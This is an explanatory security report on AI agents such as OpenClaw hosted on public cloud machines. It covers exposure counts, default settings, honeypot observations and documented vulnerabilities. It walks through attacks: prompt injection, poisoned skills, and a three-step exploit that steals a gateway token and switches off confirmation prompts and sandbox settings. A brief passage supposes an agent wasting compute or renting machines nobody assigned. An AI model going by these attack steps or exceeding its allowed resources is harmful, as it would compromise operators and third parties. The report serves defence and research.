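# AI agents on cloud machines with public network addresses: security and misuse risks, and how providers contain them

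## What changes when an AI agent has its own machine and a public address?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. The term long had no settled meaning, and Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts his wording for a security study of open-source agents and describes the loop. When a message or a scheduled trigger arrives, the program around the model assembles a prompt from that message, the agent's stored notes and a description of each tool. If the model's answer requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages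 and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The most important tool here is the shell, the text interface through which people administer Linux computers. In a plain chat window, a model can write a shell command, but a person has to decide whether to run it. An agent with a shell runs the command itself. It can install packages (ready-made software from public collections), start processes that keep running after the conversation ends, and start servers, which are programs that accept connections from other computers.

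Hosting companies say that having its own machine is what makes an agent useful. In *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, an announcement from the network and hosting company Cloudflare, Carey and Carroll claim that the most capable agents all have a computer, which lets them look around, change something, test it and carry on. Cloudflare sells such computers and the announcement contains no measurements, but the claim is plausible for programming work. An agent's mistakes can also have lasting effects on such a machine. A bad answer in a chat window does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas a badly chosen command can leave behind a running process, an open network port or a bill.

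### The machine

An agent machine, the computer on which an agent's commands run, is usually a slice of a larger physical server. The two common ways to divide a server are virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, with its own disk, network connection and kernel (the core program of an operating system). A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel. A Linux feature called namespaces hides all files, processes and networks from them except their own, and a related feature, control groups, caps their memory and processor use. Containers start faster and cost less, but virtual machines isolate customers from one another more strongly.

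Many agents need neither their own machine nor a public address. In *Building the agentic cloud*, Cloudflare's summary of a week of product launches, Lu and Wang (2026) write that some agents need a full operating system to install packages and run terminal commands, but most need only something lightweight that starts in milliseconds. Carey and Carroll's stated goal is a system in which agents use a container for less than 10% of their work. The risks of a public Linux machine therefore apply to only some agents.

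Where the agent's loop runs also matters. Carey and Carroll describe a shift from running the whole agent inside a container to running the loop elsewhere and only sending commands to the machine. With this separation, an intruder on the machine controls the environment where the commands run but does not automatically get the model, its instructions or its memory. Many of the self-hosted agents that Pirch and colleagues studied lack this separation and keep the loop, tools, memory and file access at one level of trust.

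### Addresses, ports and the direction of traffic

Every computer on a network has an IP address. Any computer on the internet can send traffic to a public address. A private address, such as one that begins with 10 or 192.168, works only inside its own network. Machines with private addresses usually share one public address through a router. They can connect to computers outside the network, but outside computers can't connect to them unless the router forwards the traffic.

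The address directs traffic to a machine, and a port, a number up to 65535, directs it to one program there. Web servers normally use ports 80 and 443. SSH, the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote Linux machine, uses port 22.

When a server program starts, it binds to an address that determines which network connections it can accept. A program bound to 127.0.0.1 (loopback) accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network interface. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers only to the container itself, so software packaged for containers often uses 0.0.0.0 to let the host connect.

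A firewall allows or blocks each network connection according to a set of rules. Some firewalls run on the machine itself, where any program with administrator rights can change the rules. Others run in the hosting provider's network, where changing them requires access to the cloud account. The rules distinguish inbound connections, which others open to the machine, from outbound connections, which the machine opens to others. A common setup blocks inbound connections except from an allowlist of permitted sources. It allows all outbound connections so that the machine can download software and call a model, but this also lets the machine attack other computers.

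In a **reverse tunnel**, a program on the machine opens an outbound connection to a relay on the internet and keeps it open, and the relay passes strangers' requests back through it. Inbound rules don't block these requests, because the machine opened the connection itself. Cloudflare (2026) offers this as a convenience for developers. Its tunnel program runs inside the agent machine and publishes a local port at a random web address, with no account or domain name needed.

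A cloud credential is a key or token that lets its holder act in a cloud account or call a paid service. A copy generally works as well as the original until the owner revokes it. An agent that handles someone's mail, calendar and files needs several credentials, which Pirch and colleagues give as one reason such agents are prime targets. Some hosting providers now keep credentials off the machine and use a proxy, a server that relays the traffic, to add them to outgoing requests.

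**Prompt injection** is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives the operator's request and the contents of a stranger's web page as one stream of text. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted text like this. The researchers think models are unlikely to resist prompt injection in the foreseeable future, and they argue that the software around the model should stay secure even when an attacker controls the model's output.

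### Three ways to host an agent

In the oldest, do-it-yourself arrangement, an operator (the person or organisation that sets an agent up and pays for it) rents a virtual machine and installs an agent on it. The best-known such agent is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published under another name in November 2025 and that a foundation now releases. People talk to it through messaging services such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. It passes their requests to an outside company's language model, and it can run shell commands, read files and use its owner's accounts. Add-ons called skills, which are written instructions sometimes accompanied by programs, extend what it can do. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub who had starred the project by May 2026. They also found over 100 entries for it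 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including 5 rated critical and 41 rated high severity. Wide use and close scrutiny raise such a count, so it does not by itself show that OpenClaw is worse built than its rivals.

An operator controls OpenClaw through its gateway, a service that receives messages and serves a control page for a web browser. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Network exposure*, the gateway listens on port 18789, using loopback when installed on an ordinary computer and 0.0.0.0 when it detects a container. It will not start on anything wider than loopback unless the operator has configured authentication. But anyone who presents the gateway's shared token or password to its web interface has the operator's full powers.

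Akamai, a hosting provider, publishes a recipe that shows how little the do-it-yourself arrangement takes. A script creates a virtual machine on the small default plan, which is enough because the model runs elsewhere. The script also creates a separate user account for OpenClaw, turns off password logins and sets up a firewall in Akamai's cloud, and the operator limits SSH to their own IP address. OpenClaw then runs as a background service that survives disconnections and reboots. To open the control page in a browser at home, the operator forwards port 18789 over SSH, and the gateway still listens only on loopback. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends the same method for personal use and reserves direct exposure to the public internet for "rare, high-risk deployments". Operators don't have to follow either guide, but those who do end up with a machine that has a public address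 and a gateway that strangers cannot reach.

In another arrangement, an agent vendor (a company that sells a ready-made agent) also supplies the machine, which it often rents from a specialised hosting provider. E2B, Tensorlake, Cloudflare and Alibaba Cloud offer such machines, usually called "sandboxes". When the agent starts a server, the platform can publish the port through its own proxy. E2B's *Sandbox public URL* describes a web address made up of the port number, a machine identifier and E2B's domain, and Tensorlake's addresses follow nearly the same pattern. Microsoft has a version for Windows programs. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* describes managed cloud computers on which an agent has its own identity and permissions and works with applications that have no programming interface.

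Many hosted agents therefore have no public IP address of their own. The public address belongs to a proxy, which reads the name in each request and passes it to the right machine. This changes how a stranger might find the agent. IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so few that a scanner can try one port on all of them. Such a scan finds a rented server with an open port but misses a service behind a proxy that responds only to requests with the correct name. The two arrangements can also be combined, since E2B's *OpenClaw gateway* gives instructions for running OpenClaw on an E2B machine.

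An agent can also rent a server itself, paying with a digital wallet or a card that its operator has funded. The operator may then never have seen the machine's settings, or may not know that the machine exists.

### A web server on port 8000

Suppose an operator asks an agent to design a web page, and the agent needs to show a draft. The quickest way is a one-line command that starts *http.server*, the web server included with Python. By default, according to its documentation, it listens on port 8000 on all interfaces and serves the files in the directory where the command ran. The agent may never have checked the settings that determine who can open the draft.

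| Setting | Who can open the page |
|---|---|
| The server listens on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the agent machine. The operator can see it only by forwarding the port over SSH or something similar |
| The server listens on 0.0.0.0, on a public IP address, with no firewall | Anyone on the internet who tries port 8000 at that address |
| The same, but a firewall refuses inbound traffic | Nobody outside, apart from any sources on an allowlist |
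| The vendor's proxy publishes the port | Anyone who has the web address, unless the proxy also demands a token |

Python's built-in web server accepts connections from other machines by default, and one command-line option limits it to local connections. A visitor may also get more than the draft. The server lists a directory's files if there is no index page, and it follows links that lead outside the directory. In E2B's demonstration of this command, the list consists of hidden configuration files from the agent's home directory. Those files are harmless, but OpenClaw also keeps its settings in a hidden folder of the home directory by default, and the settings file can contain the gateway's token. If an OpenClaw agent on a publicly reachable machine started the server from its home directory, a stranger could download that file.

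A reverse tunnel can expose a server to the internet even if the server listens only on loopback and a firewall blocks inbound connections. The tunnel program runs on the machine, so the server accepts its connections like any local program's, and its link to the outside is outbound. Cloudflare's *Preview URLs* gives the example of a Python server on port 8000 with a tunnel to it. Docker, the most widely used container software, can also expose ports despite a firewall on the machine itself. It sends traffic for the ports it publishes along a path that ordinary inbound rules don't cover, so an operator may believe that a port is shut while the internet can reach it. OpenClaw's documentation gives extra rules to close this gap and suggests scanning the machine's public address afterwards to check.

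When a proxy publishes the port, the web address often serves as the password. Cloudflare acknowledges that its quick tunnels have no authentication beyond the random address. For its more permanent preview addresses, Cloudflare generates a random 16-character token. If each character were one of 36 letters and digits, there would be about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> possible tokens, too many for anyone to try. A developer may instead choose a fixed token, but a person could guess one like "api_v1", an example in Cloudflare's documentation. Leaks are the more common danger. E2B warns that an address can leak through a shared link, a log or a web archive, and advises its customers to treat it like a credential.

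How much a leaked address matters depends on what is running behind the port. A draft page is probably of little interest to anyone, but on E2B's machines for running code, port 49999 belongs to a service that executes any code it receives. If the machine has public access, anyone with the address for that port can run programs and read files on it. According to E2B's *Restrict public access*, projects created since 30 October 2026 are private by default and require an access token with each request, while older projects keep their existing setting, which is public if their owners never saved a choice.

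Whether a server is exposed depends on whether the machine has a public address and a firewall, as well as on the server's bind address. Cloudflare tells customers whose preview page fails to load to check that the server listens on 0.0.0.0, because its usual method of publishing a port cannot reach loopback. That advice is sound on a machine with no public address, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, the same setting opens the port to everyone. An agent that has learned to use the setting in the first environment can easily repeat it in the second.

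### Four risks

Outsiders can get in through an open port. Exposing a draft on port 8000 is a small leak, but the open port may instead lead to the agent's own gateway. A gateway that accepts connections from the open internet is an exposed instance even if it requires a password. An intruder who controls the gateway can use the agent's shell, files and cloud credentials. An injected instruction can have a similar effect even when every port is closed, because the agent fetches the hostile text itself.

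The agent can waste computing power or divert it to a purpose nobody assigned. Background processes keep running while nobody watches, and the operator pays for them. A forgotten server costs little, but an agent can also start many processes or, if it holds a credential for the cloud account, rent more machines.

The agent can harm other people through its outbound traffic. A machine that can download a software package can also scan strangers' servers, flood them with requests or try to break into them. The victims see the IP address of a rented server, or one that the provider uses for several customers' outbound traffic, so their complaints go first to the hosting provider, which may know little about what the operator asked the agent to do.

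People can also rent such machines to do harm. A cheap computer that starts in seconds, runs day and night and has a public address is as useful for hosting a fraudulent website or controlling hijacked machines as it is for running a programming assistant. In these cases the agent may be doing what its operator wants, and the operator will open the ports on purpose.

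## How many agent machines can be reached from the internet, and why?

Public figures for agent machines come from internet-wide scans, because nobody keeps a register of these machines. A scanner tries a port on every IPv4 address and sends each address that answers an ordinary request, such as a browser's request for a web page. It then compares each reply with a fingerprint, a feature that identifies one piece of software, and counts the matches. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans for exposed services and shares the results in free reports, recognises a MySQL database by the greeting its server sends when a client connects. IPv6 has far too many addresses to try one by one, so Shadowserver scans from a list of up to a billion addresses already seen in use, according to its *News & Insights*.

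OpenClaw is easy to recognise because its control page has a distinctive title. The title changed with the project's name in January 2026, from "Clawdbot Control" to "Moltbot Control" and then "OpenClaw Control". A scanner can read it without logging in, so a match shows only that a gateway answered. The counts mostly leave out gateways behind a reverse tunnel or a vendor's proxy. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* mentions reports that many operators use Cloudflare's tunnels, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many do.

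### The OpenClaw counts

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, dates the earliest finding to 25 January 2026, when a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces. Censys, which scans the internet continuously, then saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, and counted 21,639 on 31 January. Its published query matches the interface's two older titles but not the newest, "OpenClaw Control". The omission probably lowered its count only slightly. On 3 February, Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reported 17,470 instances under all three titles, and only 8.8% of them had the newest one.

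The next figures come from STRIKE, the research team of the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported 28,663 addresses in 76 countries on 9 February, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported 40,214 instances on the same addresses. Three days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) put the number above 135,000. The security company Penligent relays a claim by the magazine HackMag that the number later passed 220,000.

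All of these figures come from STRIKE's work. The larger ones come from its live dashboard, Declawed, which updates every 15 minutes, so an article's figure depends on when its author checked it. Some of the growth in the counts probably came from wider scanning coverage, though SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes it to adoption. The company found its first 40,000 instances within 24 hours of starting to scan, and a new scan takes time to reach full coverage. Constantinescu also describes 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day.

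*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports 63,070 live hosts on 31 March. CyberDesserts, not Censys, produced this figure by querying Censys's data for hosts scanned since the previous day. It compared the result with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks.

The largest numbers come from a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. The blog post *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026) drew attention to it in March. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, gives a later total of 605,904 entries, including 345,097 in China and 151,562 in the United States. The Watchboard advertises a commercial service for running agents securely, so its publisher stands to gain from a high number.

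New counts of OpenClaw seem to stop after the middle of 2026. The closest figure from the second half of the year is for different software. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) counted about 4,200 exposed instances of 15 tools on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 in the same scan the day before. Agents use these tools to find and exploit weaknesses in other systems, sometimes with the owner's permission. The count for one tool tripled overnight to over 600, which accounts for most of the increase and shows how much a daily count can change.

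### Why the counts disagree

SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 instances per address. One machine can run several gateways, and a single gateway can answer on several ports or under several domain names. STRIKE searched by domain name, by certificate (the file used to verify an encrypted site's name), and by the small icon a browser shows beside a page's title. The address count is the safer estimate of the number of machines, though a few machines may share an address.

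The choice of ports matters even more. Hunt.io found about 17,500 matches when it searched by page title across every port in its data. Limiting that search to port 18789 cut the count by about half, to 8,258. That is almost the same as the 8,260 matches it found by the technical headers of the reply, a search that covered only OpenClaw's default ports. A search of the page's contents on the default ports found 6,800.

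The 53% fall reported in March can't be inferred from SecurityScorecard's February count and CyberDesserts' March count. CyberDesserts' query covered only four ports, and 63,005 of the 63,070 hosts it found were on the default port, 18789. In Hunt.io's February data, that port held 47.3% of all instances. If the share was the same at the end of March, 63,005 hosts on the default port would imply about 133,000 on all ports, almost the same number that SecurityScorecard reported in February. This doesn't prove that exposure held steady, because the share may well have changed and the two companies' fingerprints differ.

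The counts also differ in how long they keep a record. CyberDesserts included only hosts that had answered within about a day. The Watchboard's records include an activity state, according to AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, which a list would need if it kept entries for machines that had stopped responding. Rented addresses change hands often, so a list that keeps old entries grows even when the number of live gateways doesn't. This is the most likely reason the Watchboard's total is so far above the others, although fanweixiao's summary describes its entries as active.

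Some of the matches are decoys. Security researchers run honeypots, imitation services that record whoever tries to break in, and a good imitation has the same page title as the original. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) reports one day's traffic to a fake OpenClaw dashboard that answers under six hostnames. A scan that counted hostnames could count it six times. No published OpenClaw count comes with a figure for how many decoys were removed.

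Tens of thousands of gateways were reachable from the internet in February and March 2026. This figure is well supported because Censys, Hunt.io and SecurityScorecard each found it with their own data. The only evidence for totals above 100,000 is one company's dashboard and one anonymous list.

### Reachable, vulnerable and unprotected

Most of the gateways that Censys found in January still required a token, so a stranger could load the login page but not see or use the agent. Censys gave no percentage, and later scans don't seem to include one, so the number of gateways open to everyone is unknown. At least one was open, since the researcher in MITRE's January case could read credentials from the configuration file.

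Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of the observed deployments were vulnerable, and that attackers could exploit 12,812 instances through remote code execution, which means running their own commands on the machine. Those 12,812 are only 32% of 40,214 instances, or 45% of 28,663 addresses, so the 63% should not be read as the share open to remote code execution. In a slightly later snapshot quoted by Penligent, 15,200 of 42,900 addresses were apparently open to remote code execution. That is 35.4%, the same share SecurityScorecard gives on its site.

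The 63% therefore can't be the share of those totals open to remote code execution. It may cover any kind of weakness, including outdated software. STRIKE found that 78% of instances still had one of the two older names, so most of them probably lacked the security fixes of late January. The 63% may also come from a smaller, earlier snapshot. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor SiliconANGLE gives the denominator. The 35.4% figure is better because anyone can check both numbers behind it, but "vulnerable" here means that a machine appeared to have a known flaw. No one tested the 15,200 machines by breaking into them. The headline of HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* goes further than that evidence.

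### Which address does OpenClaw listen on by default?

The sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings cause the exposure. Censys writes that OpenClaw listens locally by default, but SiliconANGLE and Constantinescu, both reporting on SecurityScorecard's research, write that it listens on all network interfaces "out of the box".

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an unsigned review of the source code, settles most of this. It examined version 2026.2.6-3, which was current when STRIKE's findings came out. In that version, the command that starts the gateway used loopback unless the operator chose otherwise, but the project's file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers, set the gateway to listen on all interfaces. The review is plainly sympathetic to OpenClaw, but it quotes the relevant line of code, and OpenClaw's later documentation matches its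 account of ordinary installations.

*docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, a change to OpenClaw's documentation, records complaints from people who started the container without the Compose file and couldn't reach the gateway. The gateway listened only on loopback inside the container, so traffic forwarded from the host never arrived. The change added a note telling users to make the gateway listen beyond loopback. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still had that note in September 2026, but the project's network exposure page gives the container default as 0.0.0.0, which means all interfaces, so the note is probably out of date.

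| Version and installation | Default listening address |
|---|---|
| 2026.2.6-3, installed directly on a computer or rented server | Loopback |
| 2026.2.6-3, started with the project's Docker Compose file | All interfaces |
| Container without the Compose file, when the project added its Docker note | Loopback inside the container |
| Direct installation, documentation of September and October 2026 | Loopback |
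| Container with no bind setting, documentation of October 2026 | All interfaces inside the container |
| Clawdbot and Moltbot versions from before late January 2026 | Not settled |

Censys was therefore right about ordinary installations and SecurityScorecard about the Compose file. The uncertainty in the last row matters because most instances in STRIKE's scan had the older names, and according to the code review, those versions may have been more permissive.

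OpenClaw can listen on all interfaces and still require a password. Version 2026.2.6-3 already checked for authentication at startup, and a change on 26 January had tightened that check to require an actual secret, rather than just an authentication mode other than "none". OpenClaw now also rejects blank passwords and the placeholder secrets in published examples. In a container, listening on 0.0.0.0 doesn't by itself expose anything to the internet, because someone still has to publish the port on the host or put the container on a network that outsiders can reach.

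### How a gateway ends up on the internet

If an ordinary installation listens only on loopback, someone or something usually has to expose it to the internet. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found and traced 98.6% to hosting and cloud companies, while 36 were on internet providers' or business lines. It concluded that most were deliberate server installations, not desktop programs exposed by accident. Constantinescu mentions several reports that many instances sit in corporate address space. That is hard to reconcile with Hunt.io's sample, although a company's employees can rent cloud servers too.

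Operators often want to reach their agent from elsewhere, and a public web address is a familiar way to do it. Nearly half of the instances in Hunt.io's data answered on the standard web ports, 80 and 443. Hunt.io takes this as a sign of reverse proxies, web servers that pass outside requests to another program on the machine. Like a reverse tunnel, a reverse proxy can expose a gateway that listens only on loopback. The gateway may also treat the forwarded connections as trusted because they come from its own machine. OpenClaw now refuses forwarded connections on password-protected routes unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted.

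Operators may also expose the gateway so that chat services can reach it. Documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng processors tells operators to keep the gateway on loopback, but warns that Feishu, WeChat, WeCom and WhatsApp usually need to push messages to the server, so those channels stop working without public access. An operator who installed OpenClaw to talk to it through WeChat may open the whole gateway, even though the chat service needs only one entry point. Private tunnels and narrower firewall rules avoid this but take more work.

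Copied setup instructions can spread weak settings. E2B's recipe for running OpenClaw on one of its machines uses the token "my-gateway-token" unless the customer supplies another, and the next step, according to a comment in the code, sets "insecure control UI flags". The token has 16 characters, and OpenClaw's own security audit warns about tokens shorter than 24. Anyone who reads the recipe knows the default token, but a stranger would still need the machine's web address to try it.

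An exposed gateway often shares its machine with other services. Most of the hosts in CyberDesserts' query had SSH open, about half had an open web server, and thousands had a reachable database. About half of the hosts were at three Chinese cloud companies: roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. CyberDesserts suggests that security warnings, which were mostly in English, had reached fewer operators there. This explanation is a guess, and OpenClaw's popularity in China would produce the same pattern.

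### Other AI services

People also install AI programs other than OpenClaw on rented servers. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines whose operator used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find targets. The operator looked for Ollama, which runs language models locally; Open WebUI, a chat page for such models; and several tools for generating images and building workflows. Criminals can thus find targets with the same kind of scan that researchers use to count exposed machines.

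The clearest numbers are for tool servers. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists its tools and an agent calls them. MCP makes authentication optional. Censys found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Only about 90 of the services advertised a tool that runs commands, under 1% of either total, so the number of reachable servers is a poor guide to how many would let a stranger run commands. The botnet's control panel showed the same gap, with 12,100 MCP services marked as exploitable but only 21 MCP vulnerabilities.

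In May 2026 Microsoft described what it calls exploitable misconfigurations in its customers' cloud systems, meaning services that are open to the internet and have weak or missing authentication. By its count, 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure and let anyone reach sensitive data or operations. Microsoft had seen such servers give strangers access to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. The 15% figure doesn't conflict with Censys's 1%, since a server can leak personnel records without offering a shell. But Microsoft's figure comes from users of a security product it sells, and the company doesn't state how many servers it examined.

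Its other cases show how two defaults, internet exposure and the lack of a login, combine. Mage AI, a program for building data pipelines, had both when people installed it with its official package for Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across many machines. The package put a web page on the internet without a login, and anyone could use that page to run shell commands with nearly full control of the cluster. Microsoft saw attackers exploit this, and Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default. Kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio also have no login by default, but they are not exposed to the internet by default. A single change by an operator can therefore open them completely, whereas OpenClaw's gateway, in the versions that enforce its startup check, would still require a secret.

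Based on data from its own customers, Microsoft attributes more than half of successful attacks on cloud-native workloads, including AI workloads, to misconfiguration. If the same is true elsewhere, many of these machines would stay exposed even after updates, because updates that fix code flaws usually keep the operator's settings.

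## What do attackers do with an exposed agent, and how far can they get?

The most detailed public record of what strangers try on an exposed agent comes from a honeypot. In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security put an imitation of OpenClaw's gateway on the internet, using the usual port, 18789, and the software's earlier name, Clawdbot. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the first probes arrived within minutes and requests tailored to this gateway followed within hours.

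Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the language model and sent requests straight to the gateway's programming interface, which obeys anyone it accepts as the owner. An attacker who gets in this way doesn't have to trick a model at all. Fogel and Cohen sort the requests into three phases:

| Phase | What the attacker requests | What a real gateway would give away |
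|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The gateway's health and the clients connected to it | Confirmation that the target is genuine |
| Enumeration | Lists of agents, conversations, models, paired devices and connected machines | An idea of what is worth stealing |
| Exploitation | The configuration, past conversations and the running of a command | Credentials, private messages and control of the machine |

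One visitor sent nine requests in an order that suggests a script, starting with a connection and a health check and ending with the agent's skills and scheduled jobs. The most valuable request, midway through, was for the configuration. A real gateway of that period answered it with the owner's Anthropic and OpenAI keys, the gateway's own token or password, and the tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, all in readable form. Fogel and Cohen traced the code that returns the configuration back to its first version and found that it had never hidden the secret fields. They attributed this to an assumption that anyone who had logged in could be trusted.

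The article's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Fogel and Cohen list seven source addresses, one of which sent 67% of the traffic. That address also sent the requests for connected machines, which made up 16% of the total. Fogel and Cohen read these requests as a sign that attackers want to move on to other computers, but the requests may only reflect what one person's script does. The article doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the experiment, so the 1% of traffic from one address may have been a single short visit.

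In Fogel and Cohen's log, the requests to run a command used a method called "tool", which the gateway doesn't have, although they write that every method the attackers tried exists in its code. They believe these requests were aimed at a flaw in a different program, a connector for Google's Gemini models, and that somebody had added Clawdbot's file paths to a general scanning kit. On a real gateway, these requests would have failed. The requests for configuration and chat history would have worked if the attacker had got past the login. Because the gateway in the experiment was a decoy, the results can't show that anyone lost a credential. Some visitors asked for an older version of the gateway's protocol, which shows only that they were looking for unpatched machines, though Fogel and Cohen take it as a hint that attackers were finding them.

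### The two flaws fixed on 26 January

Getting past the login was easy on some gateways until OpenClaw's developers fixed two flaws on 26 January 2026.

One flaw affected operators who had never set a password or token. The gateway's authentication mode depended on which of these was in its settings, and defaulted to "none" if neither was. Anyone who could connect had full access. The developers changed the default to require a token and removed the "none" mode on the same day.

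The other flaw affected gateways behind a reverse proxy. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine, on the assumption that only the owner could make them. If the proxy ran on the same machine, as it often does, every request it forwarded appeared to come from 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address, so the gateway trusted requests from strangers too. Since the fix, the gateway detects forwarded requests by the extra headers that proxies add, and treats them as local only if the operator has listed the proxy as trusted.

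The second flaw may have exposed a lot of machines, because many of the instances in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* seemed to sit behind a proxy and the scan ran only a week after the fix. Nobody has published a count of how many were still running the old code.

### What researchers have demonstrated

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, published on 9 February 2026, covers four cases, all carried out by researchers. In the January case of the exposed control interfaces, the researcher read credentials and also used the chat page to tell the agent to use its skills, which gave the researcher root access, the highest level of privilege, inside the container. MITRE doesn't report an escape from the container to the host. Even without one, an attacker could have used the stolen credentials from any computer.

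In another case, researchers published a poisoned skill in OpenClaw's public registry and exploited a weakness in the registry's interface to make it look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, though that count probably doesn't accurately reflect how many people installed it.

The best-known flaw, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, needs no exposed port. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) describes the cause: OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29 takes a gateway's address from a link, connects to it without asking and sends along the owner's token. The attack has three steps:

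1. The owner clicks a link, or visits a page, that the attacker has prepared. The control page opens in the owner's browser and sends the token to the attacker's server.
2. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's gateway, then switches off the confirmation prompts and changes the sandbox settings.
3. The attacker runs commands on the host.

According to MITRE, the whole attack takes milliseconds. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that it works even on a gateway that listens only on loopback, because the victim's own browser makes the connection. A firewall that blocks inbound traffic therefore doesn't reliably stop it. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fix to 30 January.

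Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) described a related mistake, in which a tool accepted a gateway address without enough checks, so an attacker could make the OpenClaw machine connect to a destination of their choice. In June, GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) described a flaw in how OpenClaw compared shell commands with its allowlist. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the June flaw, but it made that assessment only a day after publication.

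MITRE labels most of the attack techniques "demonstrated" and the rest "realized". The realized ones are supply-chain attacks, such as malicious skills, and data theft through an agent's tools. MITRE says these have occurred "elsewhere in the wild", which doesn't make clear whether OpenClaw's users were among the victims.

### Reports of hijacked agents

Claims that criminals have hijacked OpenClaw machines in large numbers come mostly from companies that sell protection. Cheek (2026) writes in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, an article for the security company Flare, that several groups began exploiting the software within 72 hours of it becoming popular. The article lists stolen keys, intercepted messages and data-stealing malware as confirmed, but describes no individual victim or machine. It reports more than 30,000 exposed instances. A repost by HEAL Security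 describes these as *compromised*, a much stronger claim, but gives no new evidence.

Cheek also links CVE-2026-25253 to ClawHavoc, a campaign of malicious skills, although the flaw has nothing to do with skills. The article is more convincing about the campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and the like, and their setup instructions told users to run a command that downloaded malware. The malware targeted Macs and Windows computers, so it threatened people who ran OpenClaw at home more than those who rented Linux servers. Other skills in the same marketplace opened a shell to the attacker's server and sent off keys and passwords, which could also work on a rented server. Both methods rely on the operator installing the malicious code, so neither needs an open port.

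In March 2026 the bot-detection company DataDome claimed in *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* to have found a botnet of hijacked OpenClaw servers. Its researchers took the addresses of OpenClaw instances from internet scans and looked for them in traffic to their customers' websites. They found mass copying of prices and product listings, attempts to take over accounts, and payment fraud, mainly against travel and retail sites. About half of the requests were scans for vulnerabilities.

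This method can detect bad traffic from machines that run OpenClaw, but it can't show whether a server was hijacked or rented by a scraper. DataDome observes that such servers are cheap and quick to set up, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants disposable machines. That would explain the traffic without any hijacking. DataDome also gives no number of compromised machines. Two months later, *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (guofei, 2026), a post from a security laboratory at Texas A&M University, still described OpenClaw botnets as something that could happen.

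None of these accounts documents a specific OpenClaw machine being taken over to mine cryptocurrency or join a botnet. It has probably happened, since Microsoft saw attackers exploit similar software, including exposed Mage AI pages, and the operator of the NadMesh botnet searched for exposed AI services in general. But the published evidence of heavy probing and malicious skills on OpenClaw is much stronger than the evidence of mass hijacking.

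### Theft and resale of model access

There is better evidence of a trade in stolen access to language models, often called LLMjacking. Model providers charge by use, so access through an open model server or a stolen key can be resold, and the owner pays for the buyer's use. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar's honeypots, which imitated AI services, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* gives an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording.

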